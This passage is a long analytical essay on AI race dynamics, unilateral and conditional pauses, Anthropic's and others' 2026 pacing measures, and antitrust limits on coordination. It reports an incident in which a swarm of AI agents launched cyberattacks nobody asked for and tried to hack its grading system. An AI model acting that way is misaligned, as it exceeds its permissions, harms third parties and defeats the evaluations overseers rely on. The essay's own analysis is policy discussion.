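| Arms race | −1 | −10 | 9 | 0 |
| Suicide race | −11 | −10 | −11 | 0 |
| 50% risk | −6 | −10 | −1 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, a player does better by building in the arms race and by holding back in the suicide race, so nobody in the suicide race needs a threat or a treaty to hold back. In the third game, each player does best by copying the other. Grace argues that people often assume they are in an arms race when they may be in one of the other games.

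In April 2026 Grace used an analogy to make the same point, that people can be racing when it isn't in their interest. Several cities are hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates, and nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities do it isn't a good enough reason to join in.

If stopping is in a developer's own interest, good information may be enough to make it stop. Grace observes that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand without any agreement, because almost nobody wants to eat it. A closer example is the genetic manipulation of humans, which many countries barely pursue even though it might make them more competitive. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, also thinks there is little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time, since people are unlikely to forget a technology with so much to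 offer.

### Developers who think the risk is low

The argument is weaker for a developer who expects AI to go well. With Grace's payoffs, if *d* is the chance that building destroys everything, building alone is worth 9 − 20*d*, which is better than holding back when *d* is below 0.45. If the rival is already building, joining in is worth −1 − 10*d* and holding back is worth −10, so joining is better when *d* is below 0.9. A developer who puts the risk at 10% is therefore in an ordinary arms race. One OpenAI employee, for example, wrote in 2025 that the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades were tiny, and felt good about speeding up capabilities.

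But the payoffs are invented, as Grace stresses, and losing everything to extinction is surely worse than losing a race. If a catastrophe means losing 100 units instead of 10, a developer would build alone only if the risk were below about 8%, so one who put the risk at 10% would hold back as long as the rival did. Once the rival is building, though, the larger loss doesn't change the decision. The developer should still build unless the risk is above 90%, because in this game a second builder adds no danger.

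Real competitors may well add danger by making each other hurry. Suppose the risk is 10% with one builder. Holding back is worth 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−100) = −19. If a second builder raises the risk to 18%, joining is also worth −19, and if it raises the risk further, holding back is better. So even a fairly optimistic developer can have a selfish reason to stay out of a race that someone else has started. The strength of this reason depends on how many others are already racing, as in Polborn's model.

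Grace also built a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, AGI built without safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into capabilities. A developer that puts all its effort into safety is certain to lose the race, but this is still its best choice, because half of the benefit of its work reaches the rival, and a safer rival is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. The example is a good answer to the idea that a low risk always favours racing, but it depends on the rival using the research and the developer not much minding who wins. It also supports switching to safety work more than closing down, which would give the rival no research to use.

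Developers also disagree about the risk, and this may be the most serious difficulty. Suppose that in Grace's original game one developer puts the risk at 10% and the other at 50%. The first builds whatever the second does. The second would hold back if the first did, but since the first builds, it does better by building too. Both could hold back only if the less worried developer raised its estimate above 45%, or faced some other consequence bad enough to make building unattractive. Persuading the more worried developer that the race is dangerous doesn't help, because it already believes that.

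## Staying in the race to keep a careful developer in front

A developer who thinks the risk is low may go ahead whatever more worried people do. Suppose the founder in the earlier example puts the chance of safety without the group's help at 0.7 instead of 0.5. To the founder, starting alone is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40, compared with 10 for staying out, so the founder starts even if the group's threat to refuse is completely believable. The group still thinks the unaided chance is 0.5, so by its own estimate, carrying out the threat leaves it 27 worse off (−55 instead of −28) without stopping the founder.

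If the founder's estimate of 0.7 were right, and help still raised the chance to 0.8, refusing would be worth −37 to the group, only 9 less than helping. Help is therefore worth most when the founder is badly overconfident, but overconfident founders are also the hardest to deter. The group could try to persuade the founder that the estimate is too high, but its threat to refuse would start to influence the founder only if the estimate fell below 0.55.

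### Plan A and Plan C

Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following among people who worry about AI, made a broader case against refusal in *Against SURA*, which he posted in autumn 2026. He sorts strategies into two classes. Plan A is a global pause in AI development, and Plan C covers what people might do without one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sets out the version of Plan C that Alexander wants to keep possible in *Contra Scott on SURA*:

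1. Careful companies race, and widen their lead over the others as much as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree to pause among themselves. There may be only one of them by then.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

Alexander's own word for the careful companies is "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that the alignment problem is serious.

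Alexander prefers Plan A, a global pause, but as Mowshowitz summarises his view, he objects to people who pursue it in ways that spoil Plan C. A global pause probably won't happen, so a large share of the futures that turn out well get there through Plan C. Plan A needs public alarm, politicians who understand the problem and technology for checking that everyone has stopped, while Plan C needs leading companies that take alignment seriously. If those companies stop and their most worried staff quit, people who care less will build the first superintelligence. Alexander would support Plan A while preparing for Plan C, and he thinks unilateral stopping gives up Plan C for a better chance at Plan A.

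He also thinks stopping hurts Plan A itself. For example, a company that leaves the race could lose its influence over governments. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed AI legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Politicians might pay less attention to such a proposal from the head of a company that had closed. But they did pay attention to Coxon, who had just resigned, so leaving doesn't always reduce influence.

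Alexander argues that stopping unilaterally makes sense only for someone who holds some combination of four beliefs: alignment is very likely to fail, at least under Plan C; racing is wrong in itself; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help to bring about a pause. Mowshowitz answers that the list is incomplete, so stopping could be right even if all four were false. He agrees that much of the hope may lie in Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks that public awareness, educated politicians and companies that take alignment seriously each help both plans, though to different degrees. He accepts that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C but expects reasonable ones to help it. He adds that the world can prepare for both plans without every person or group preparing for both.

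### How good Plan C has to be

Some invented figures help show where the disagreement lies. Suppose a global pause would give a 95% chance of safety, and a race among only the less careful companies would give 50%. While the careful companies keep racing, the chance of a pause is 10%. If they stop and raise the alarm, that chance should rise, but they lose whatever extra safety Plan C would provide. The last column shows how likely a pause would have to become for stopping to be the better choice.

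| Chance of safety under Plan C | Overall chance of safety if careful companies keep racing | Chance of a pause needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.725 | above 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.635 | above 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.545 | above 10% |

If Plan C is good, stopping is justified only if it makes a pause five times as likely, which would be hard for a few companies to achieve. Any improvement in the odds of a pause is enough to justify stopping if a careful winner would be no safer than a careless one. People who disagree about SURA may therefore agree about politics but differ on how much a careful company could do with its lead.

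One person's resignation needs a different calculation because it only slightly changes the chance of a pause and Plan C's chance of safety. In the first row, making a pause one percentage point more likely adds a quarter of a point to the overall chance of safety, while taking one point off Plan C's chance of safety subtracts nine-tenths of a point. A resignation is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of a pause by at least 3.6 times as many points as it takes off Plan C's chance of safety. A safety researcher's quiet departure probably doesn't meet that threshold, but Coxon's very public resignation may well have. This supports Mowshowitz's view that it isn't obvious whether a given act of stopping helps or harms.

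### Anthropic's reasons for competing

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that slowing AI down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. But a slowdown that only let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Anthropic says one company could pause immediately, but this would mainly change who was in front. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

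Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives an economic version of the argument. Mechanize, an AI startup, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent. Decker argues that companies can reduce the danger by monitoring AI more closely during training, or by delaying when something looks risky, but both are expensive, and only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If that is right, Plan A has more time to succeed than Alexander's argument suggests, and a lead held today matters less.

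Amodei relies on a different benefit of being in front, which he calls a "Race to the Top" and distinguishes from building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. A successful company can show that responsible practices are possible, publish safety techniques for others to adopt, and attract talented people whom its rivals also want. Its rivals then have a reason to copy it. If this works, Anthropic makes other companies' models safer as well as its own, and the overall risk is lower than if Anthropic didn't exist.

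Amodei admits that leading gives a company more influence but also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy, despite many mistakes. But he also says the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. That makes his argument a better reason to stay in the industry than to lead it. A company could give up part of its lead, keep much of its influence and do less to accelerate everyone else.

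His other reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The company's participation therefore depends on its own estimate of the risk, as the optimistic founder's does.

### A lead of less than a month

Plan C needs a lead long enough to be useful. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic probably won't have one. CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. After that, it would let AI rapidly improve itself and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single step that would secure the world against dangerous AI. Judging by the current state of the race, CA23 expects Anthropic to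 have less than a month for the pause.

Scores for released models are consistent with a small lead. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, put the two companies exactly level in late November. This is weak evidence, since both have stronger models that they haven't released. It also doesn't measure their joint lead over everyone else, which is the lead that matters if OpenAI counts as careful and would pause too. If it doesn't, Anthropic may have almost no lead to use up by pausing. Plan C therefore depends heavily on which companies count as careful, and on whether they would trust one another when they were closest to winning.

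In September 2026, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment. He thinks that models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so pausing then made little sense, but that today's models are well worth studying. This supports Plan C's idea of saving time for late in the race. But a month is at most a twelfth of the time he wants, so he has good reason to seek agreement with other companies instead of relying on Anthropic's lead.

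A defender could answer that AI will do much of the research, so a month may soon produce far more progress than it does now. Anthropic describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of AI agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

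That is an impressive result, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. During a Plan C pause, the company would also be relying on help from AI it didn't yet trust to make AI trustworthy. Meanwhile, the companies behind it would have fast AI researchers of their own.

A short lead also strengthens the argument against pausing alone while weakening the promise that staying in front will help with safety later. If rivals are a month behind, Anthropic is right that pausing alone would soon put someone else in front, but it would also have little time to use if it stayed ahead. A company with a year's lead could do much more with it, and could also pause for several months today without losing its place. CA23 makes two concessions that don't depend on a long lead. It grants that Anthropic has probably improved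 some competitors' safety practices, and that its strategy might be the best available if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible.

### Is Plan C different from open racing?

*Contra Scott on SURA* compares Plan C with a more belligerent post by an American technology entrepreneur. Buterin thinks both make much the same argument in practice, that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good people, and so we should build it first. He uses one of Alexander's older ideas against him. In the 2010s Alexander distinguished symmetric weapons, which work equally well for good and bad people, from asymmetric ones such as logical debate, which favour whoever is right. Racing is a symmetric weapon, since a company doesn't need good values to build AI quickly.

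The two plans differ at the end, when only Plan C includes a pause and a switch to safety work. That difference would last less than a month if the lead turns out to be that short. Before the pause, a rival or a foreign government would see a company accelerating as fast as it could under either plan, and would probably respond to both in the same way.

Alexander replied that he also favours bargains that benefit everyone. In the part Pace quotes, he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that the second might fail, but rejects the idea that people should then press the better side to surrender. Besides the comparison with Ukraine, he says that he wants mutual nuclear disarmament but wouldn't ask one country to disarm alone. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and wouldn't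 ask them to drop out of a race and let the Republicans win. He also stays on Twitter, which he hates, because bad people would dominate it if the good ones left.

Pace changes these examples so that the better side's success is dangerous too. In the nuclear version, firing more than 100 weapons would destroy all crops and cause human extinction. One country is secretly building enough weapons to blackmail the strongest power, and another starts building its own to make the threat first. In the social media version, a platform so addictive that users are dying acquires an equally deadly competitor. Its founders plan to make it safe once everyone has joined.

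Alexander's analogies fit if a careful company's AI would be much safer than a careless one's. A country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without firing them, and in his example a Democratic victory doesn't carry the same danger as a Republican one. Pace's analogies fit if building advanced AI is dangerous whoever does it, as in the bottom row of the table. Pace also imagines an authority that can punish both sides, or a person free to condemn both, whereas Alexander asks what to do after attempts at agreement have failed. Irving proposes a middle course in which a company pauses but resumes if the others don't pause.

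### What founders can expect from careful people

Someone following Plan C helps whichever of the likely winners they judge safest. This is sensible for one person in a race that already exists, but as a general rule it lets the next founder expect a good deal of help. The founder in the original example needed only slightly more than a one-in-six chance of help. If careful people are known to join the safest of the leading projects, a founder who expects to run such a project can expect a much higher chance than that.

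The rule gives founders some reason to be careful, since the most reckless project gets no help. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but it describes the kind of selective help that led the founder in the earlier example to start carefully.

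The standard is weak because it is relative. If every other leading project has a 0.3 chance of turning out safe, one with a 0.4 chance qualifies for help, even though the people helping would much rather it didn't exist. A founder also has to look like a possible winner, which is a reason to hurry. And a developer may only need to look careful while it is recruiting. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* argues that OpenAI once attracted many talented people with its nonprofit structure, and that Anthropic now does the same with public statements that don't match its lobbying. OpenAI restructured long after many of those people had joined.

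Alexander's reply to Buterin doesn't deal with this problem, because it concerns which side to support once a contest is under way. Amodei comes closer when he argues that Anthropic lowers the overall risk by existing. If he is right, it was good to encourage its founders. But any founder can believe the same about a new company, and careful people who join the company most likely to win can't discourage the founders who are wrong. The main companies already exist, so a defender of Plan C could say it is too late to deter them. But their investors and executives are still deciding how fast to go, and they can make those decisions expecting their most worried employees to stay.

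## Pausing on conditions

A company that wants everyone to slow down, but fears losing its place if it stops alone, can promise its rivals that it will pause if they do. It can also pause first and tell them it will resume if they don't pause too, or it can accept a small slowdown whatever they do. The first two options are forms of conditional abstention, which means refusing or pausing on terms that depend on what others do.

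| Offer | Who moves first | What a rival learns | Cost if the rival ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to follow | The rival | The company says it would accept a mutual pause | Almost nothing |
| Provisional pause | The company | The company will give up progress for a chance of a mutual pause | The progress it loses before it resumes |
| Small slowdown | The company | The company will bear a small cost for safety | A small loss with each new model |

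### When a pause invites a pause

In Grace's arms race, a rival would respond to a pause by racing ahead. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that AI could be more like a stag hunt, where the rival may want to pause too. In his example with two countries, one country estimates that the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence, 60% if its competitor builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes.

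The same figures can describe two companies. Suppose each values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1 and a world its rival leads at 0.5. If neither rushes and humanity survives, the result is worth 0.75 to each. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. These illustrative values give each company the following expected payoffs.

| | Rival rushes | Rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Company rushes | 0.35 | 0.5 |
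| Company goes slowly | 0.2 | 0.675 |

Each company does best by matching the other. If neither can see what the other is doing, a company should go slowly only if it thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to do the same.

When one company visibly pauses, its rival no longer faces that uncertainty. The rival can get 0.675 by pausing too or 0.5 by continuing to race. If the first company would resume in response, racing is worth less than 0.5 to the rival, and as little as 0.35 if the pause has not set the first company back. The threat to resume is credible because a company whose rival is racing gets more by racing (0.35) than by holding back (0.2).

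A promise to follow may not remove the need for one company to risk pausing first. With these payoffs the company would keep its promise, but its rival doesn't know the payoffs. A company that puts the risk of extinction at only 5% would value winning alone at 0.95 and any mutual pause at no more than 0.75. It would want its rival to stop but would not want to follow, yet it could make the same promise without giving anything up. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. Even if both companies sincerely promise to follow, each may wait for the other indefinitely.

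A provisional pause is harder to fake because the developer gives something up by pausing. Carlsmith thinks such signals matter, since two sides that each expect the other to race can both end up racing as a result. But he accepts that some developers may race whatever anyone else does, perhaps because they don't believe in the danger. A pause can't persuade a developer like that, though it can show others that the developer had the chance to stop.

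### Irving's provisional pause

Irving wants a leading company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to announce that it has stopped capability research. It could stop only its frontier training runs, or also the smaller experiments that help make models more capable. The staff who did this work would move to alignment and products instead of losing their jobs. If others didn't follow, the company would resume training.

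The company would also decide for itself what counted as pausing. It could define the pause in terms of its existing teams and projects, which would disrupt its other work much less than a definition negotiated with competitors. It would say from the start that it hoped to strengthen the definition with other companies and countries over time. But the company could choose a convenient definition, and a rival would discount the pause if the company seemed to have stopped only work it could easily spare.

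This plan avoids part of Alexander's objection to unilateral stopping, because a company that resumes hasn't left the race to less careful people. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", which means slowing down without falling behind, from "dropping out of the race", which means slowing down even though others will overtake. If a company is three weeks ahead and waits six weeks for its rivals to respond, it comes back about three weeks behind. If leads are as short as CA23 expects, the company would have to keep a provisional pause brief or accept losing first place for a while. Product work would at least keep its existing models bringing in money.

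Irving disputes that a promise to pause if rivals do must be easier to obtain than an unconditional pause. Any company willing to pause unconditionally should also be willing to pause if its rivals did, and some more reluctant companies might agree too. But Irving argues that a company making the conditional promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, interpreted with the help of game theory, and that companies don't tend to act on such evidence.

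Suppose a rival announces that it has cancelled its next large training run, but keeps running small experiments and using its current model to write better training data. Anyone at the company who would prefer to carry on can reasonably say that the rival hasn't paused. An order to stop the company's own training runs leaves much less to argue about.

Irving's argument is convincing about the start of a pause but less so about its end. A company that has paused provisionally must eventually decide whether its rivals have followed, and it will have the same ambiguous evidence. It will also be losing ground every week, which gives it a strong incentive to conclude that they haven't. The advantage of pausing first is that by then its rivals will have seen a real pause and had time to respond.

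A company can avoid judging its rivals' conduct by tying its pause to a test result. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause some of their work if a model fails. Other developers would learn of the result and pause related work. They would all resume only after the danger had been analysed and they had met certain safety thresholds. In one version, pausing is completely voluntary and relies on public pressure. Companies could probably agree more easily on whether a model had failed a test than on whether a rival was sincere, but each would then have a reason to want easy tests.

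### The companies' moves in 2026

The 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked for tools to pace AI, but did not offer to pause or even promise to follow a pause. The signatories included Amodei, Safe Superintelligence head Ilya Sutskever, and senior scientists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

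On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

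*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of three competitors supported him within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed that afternoon "that we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

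Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But these statements were vaguer than a promise to follow. None specified how much anyone would slow down, or when, and Berkowitz noted that the companies still had to agree on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

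Altman did make a more specific commitment, saying OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with office badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Embedding evaluators doesn't slow either company much, but evaluators inside each company could tell the others whether it had really paused, which would reduce the ambiguity that worries Irving.

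By the time Amodei published Part 2 of his essay on 30 November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He now proposed a law that would require them, along with risk assessments, independent testing, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. He suggested that the speed limit be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trained a significantly more capable model, during which it couldn't use that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

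Anthropic adopted a shorter version on its own, as an experiment. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) attributes the delay to safety and security concerns. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work.

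| Amodei's measure | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Nobody else's |
| 14-day wait and later pretraining | Nobody else's |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every frontier company | The US government's, since Amodei proposes it as law |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Other companies' in democratic countries, with government support for some forms |
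| International limits | Foreign governments', including China's |

Amodei thinks international limits on AI range from fairly easy to very hard for governments to agree on. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

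Moving staff to safety work and delaying a training run looks a little like Irving's proposal, but Anthropic set no condition and its other capability research continues. A rival also can't learn much from the delay, because a company with security problems might have delayed anyway. In June Anthropic expected to join a verified pause, which is in some tension with Amodei's claim in Part 2 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He may mean a complete halt rather than a short, shared pause, but a rival deciding whether to pause first would have some reason to doubt that Anthropic would follow.

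### How much time a waiting period gains

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, welcomed Amodei's idea of a waiting period but wanted a longer one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that applying Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay these milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These estimates are medians of wide ranges.

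Lifland estimates that the delay to pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because the rest of the company's research continues. If the company repeats a two-week wait with each new model, it therefore probably slows dangerous progress more than it would with a six-week delay to one large project, even though the six-week delay sounds like a bigger sacrifice.

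Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. The waits have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These results fit Lifland's fairly well, but Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

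Even 126 days is much less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for, though he describes the 14-day wait as a first small step. Lifland sees some value in practising the wait, and a company that has learned to keep a new model out of its research for two weeks may find it easier to do so for three months.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was much less forgiving. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would take Anthropic past the point where it could stop its AI. If no progress happened during the waits, the six 14-day waits would add 84 days. He meant this to be generous, and the simulations suggest it was, since they give less than half as much.

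Häggström's more basic objection is to the conditions. As he reads the essay, Amodei would like a longer wait but won't adopt one without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. This argument is strong against a company that thinks its own work is likely to be catastrophic, but weaker against Amodei, who believes careful developers can make the risks very small.

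### Pausing first, then negotiating with China

The AI Futures Project doesn't share Amodei's confidence. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China. Amodei acknowledged in September that a slowdown among democracies can last only as long as that lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. If both are right, slowing down within the United States can help, but making the risk very small also requires an agreement with China.

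Lifland therefore recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then push hard for an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. Even then, the United States would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China down too.

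This is Irving's provisional pause with governments in place of companies. It has the same advantage over a promise to follow, since China would see an actual pause before deciding anything. It also has the same weakness, because American officials would have to judge whether China was determined to race, perhaps from incomplete intelligence, while their lead shrank. Some would want to resume development after the first difficult month of talks. China might also see little reason to hurry, because a pause during negotiations would give it time to catch up. How serious this is depends on whether Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI more than they want to win.

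Better ways of detecting violations would make the pause safer to offer. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a report from a group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. The group thinks a pause of at least ten years would be feasible if leaders wanted to pause on the condition that they could be confident others were pausing too, or that cheating would be detected reasonably soon. Manufacturers would stop producing chips suitable for training frontier models, and governments would gradually phase out most or all of those already in use. The replacements could run approved models but wouldn't be practical for training new ones, so a government that wanted to break the agreement would also need to obtain suitable chips. But the group assumes that leaders already want a mutual pause, and doesn't explain how to persuade those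 who don't.

The AI Futures Project and Amodei also disagree about what to limit. The group prefers a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Amodei has more confidence in blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. One popular version of that approach requires a company to produce a safety case, which is an argument that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. The company must halt development if outside auditors aren't convinced.

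Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares such pacing to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, with brakes that may work less well than expected. He also says nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under commercial pressure, auditors might approve dangerous work. A cap also helps when a pause depends on others, because a rival can check a number more easily than it can judge a safety argument, and so would have firmer grounds for deciding whether to keep its side of a bargain.

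### Competition law

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Six days after Amodei's September essay, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions worth less. The subscribers say the coordination began to take shape with the July statement, and that most of it happened on 12 September, when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed the essay.

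The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company deciding to do so by itself. On that view, Anthropic's 14-day wait is acceptable, while the law forbids competitors to exchange promises to follow. A provisional pause falls somewhere in between. The company stops on its own, but says it will resume unless others follow. This invites them to respond, and a court might treat a matching pause as evidence of an agreement.

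The vagueness of the September endorsements probably helps the companies legally. Their leaders praised a direction without setting any limit, so it is hard to say what they agreed to do. An agreement with a shared waiting period and a way to check compliance would be more useful but easier to challenge in court. A court might still uphold it as a reasonable safety measure, particularly if it was narrow and the danger was well documented.

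Lawyers and business groups are still arguing about whether companies need special protection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked several contributors about this, and one of the options it gave them was that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. Amodei wrote in September that it would help if the government mediated discussions between companies "or at least" enabled them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Altman's statement that OpenAI could begin addressing safety without waiting for an exemption or new legislation gives their suspicion some support. But his statement applies more to measures a company can take alone than to a joint limit on speed, where the legal risk is greatest.

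Legislation would avoid much of the problem. If Congress required every frontier company to wait 60 days, no company would need its competitors' agreement or have to guess whether they meant what they said. In the passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei adds that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. A company could then have reason to be more careful than the law required, even if its rivals weren't.

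## Does expected help encourage people to start?

An agreement among today's AI companies to slow down doesn't bind someone who founds a new company next year. If people expect safety-minded researchers and others to help once a project exists, that may persuade some to start who would otherwise have stayed out. It can also lead someone who was going to start anyway to take less care, which is moral hazard.

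The earlier example of a founder and a group of safety researchers shows how different the two effects can be in size. The founder starts only because of the expected help. Now suppose the founder can also drop a precaution, which saves 15 units but raises the chance of disaster without help from 0.5 to 0.6. Each extra 0.1 of risk is as bad for the founder as losing 20 units, so a founder who expects no help keeps the precaution. The group's help removes three-fifths of the danger, so with help, dropping the precaution adds only 0.04 to the risk. This is as bad as losing 8 units, which is less than the 15 saved, so the founder drops it.

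This carelessness lowers the group's expected payoff from −28 to −31.6. The decision to start did nearly eight times as much harm, lowering it from 0 to −28. The project is also much safer with help than without it. Even if the founder were so careless that an unaided project was certain to end in disaster, help would cut the risk to 0.4, below the original 0.5. This result depends partly on the assumption that help removes a fixed share of the danger. Helpers who reassured the founder without making the project much safer could do more harm than good. But some precautions work only if experts design them, and in those cases expecting help would give the founder a reason to take more care.

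### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan described a similar problem in 1975. In its simplest form, a donor decides whether to give someone money, and the recipient decides whether to work. The donor prefers to give whether or not the recipient works, but would rather give to someone who does. The recipient most wants the money without working. Since the money will come anyway, the recipient doesn't work, and the donor ends up paying for the behaviour that makes the gift necessary.

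According to ProMarket, an economics publication, Buchanan was also writing about "strategic courage". A donor with this courage refuses to help now, even though refusing is painful, so that people behave differently later.

*Altruism and Strategic Courage* points out that Buchanan assumed nothing about the donor's motives, though economists often assume that the donor is an altruist. It argues that altruism alone doesn't explain the dilemma. The donor must also dislike helping someone who gives nothing in return. That fits AI quite well. Safety researchers don't need goodwill towards a founder to want to help, because a disaster would hurt them too, and they may strongly resent having to choose.

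The comparison between donors and safety researchers is weaker when it comes to the harm a refusal can do. If a donor refuses to help, the recipient suffers most and can respond by finding work. If safety researchers refuse, they increase a danger to everybody, including the many people who had no say in whether the project started. A donor can also refuse this year and see whether the recipient works next year, but if a refusal contributed to an AI catastrophe, there might be no later founders to learn from it.

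### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that firms in socialist economies paid little attention to profit because they knew the state would cover their losses. He called this a soft budget constraint. Dewatripont and Maskin explain in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) how it can arise even when the funder cares only about money.

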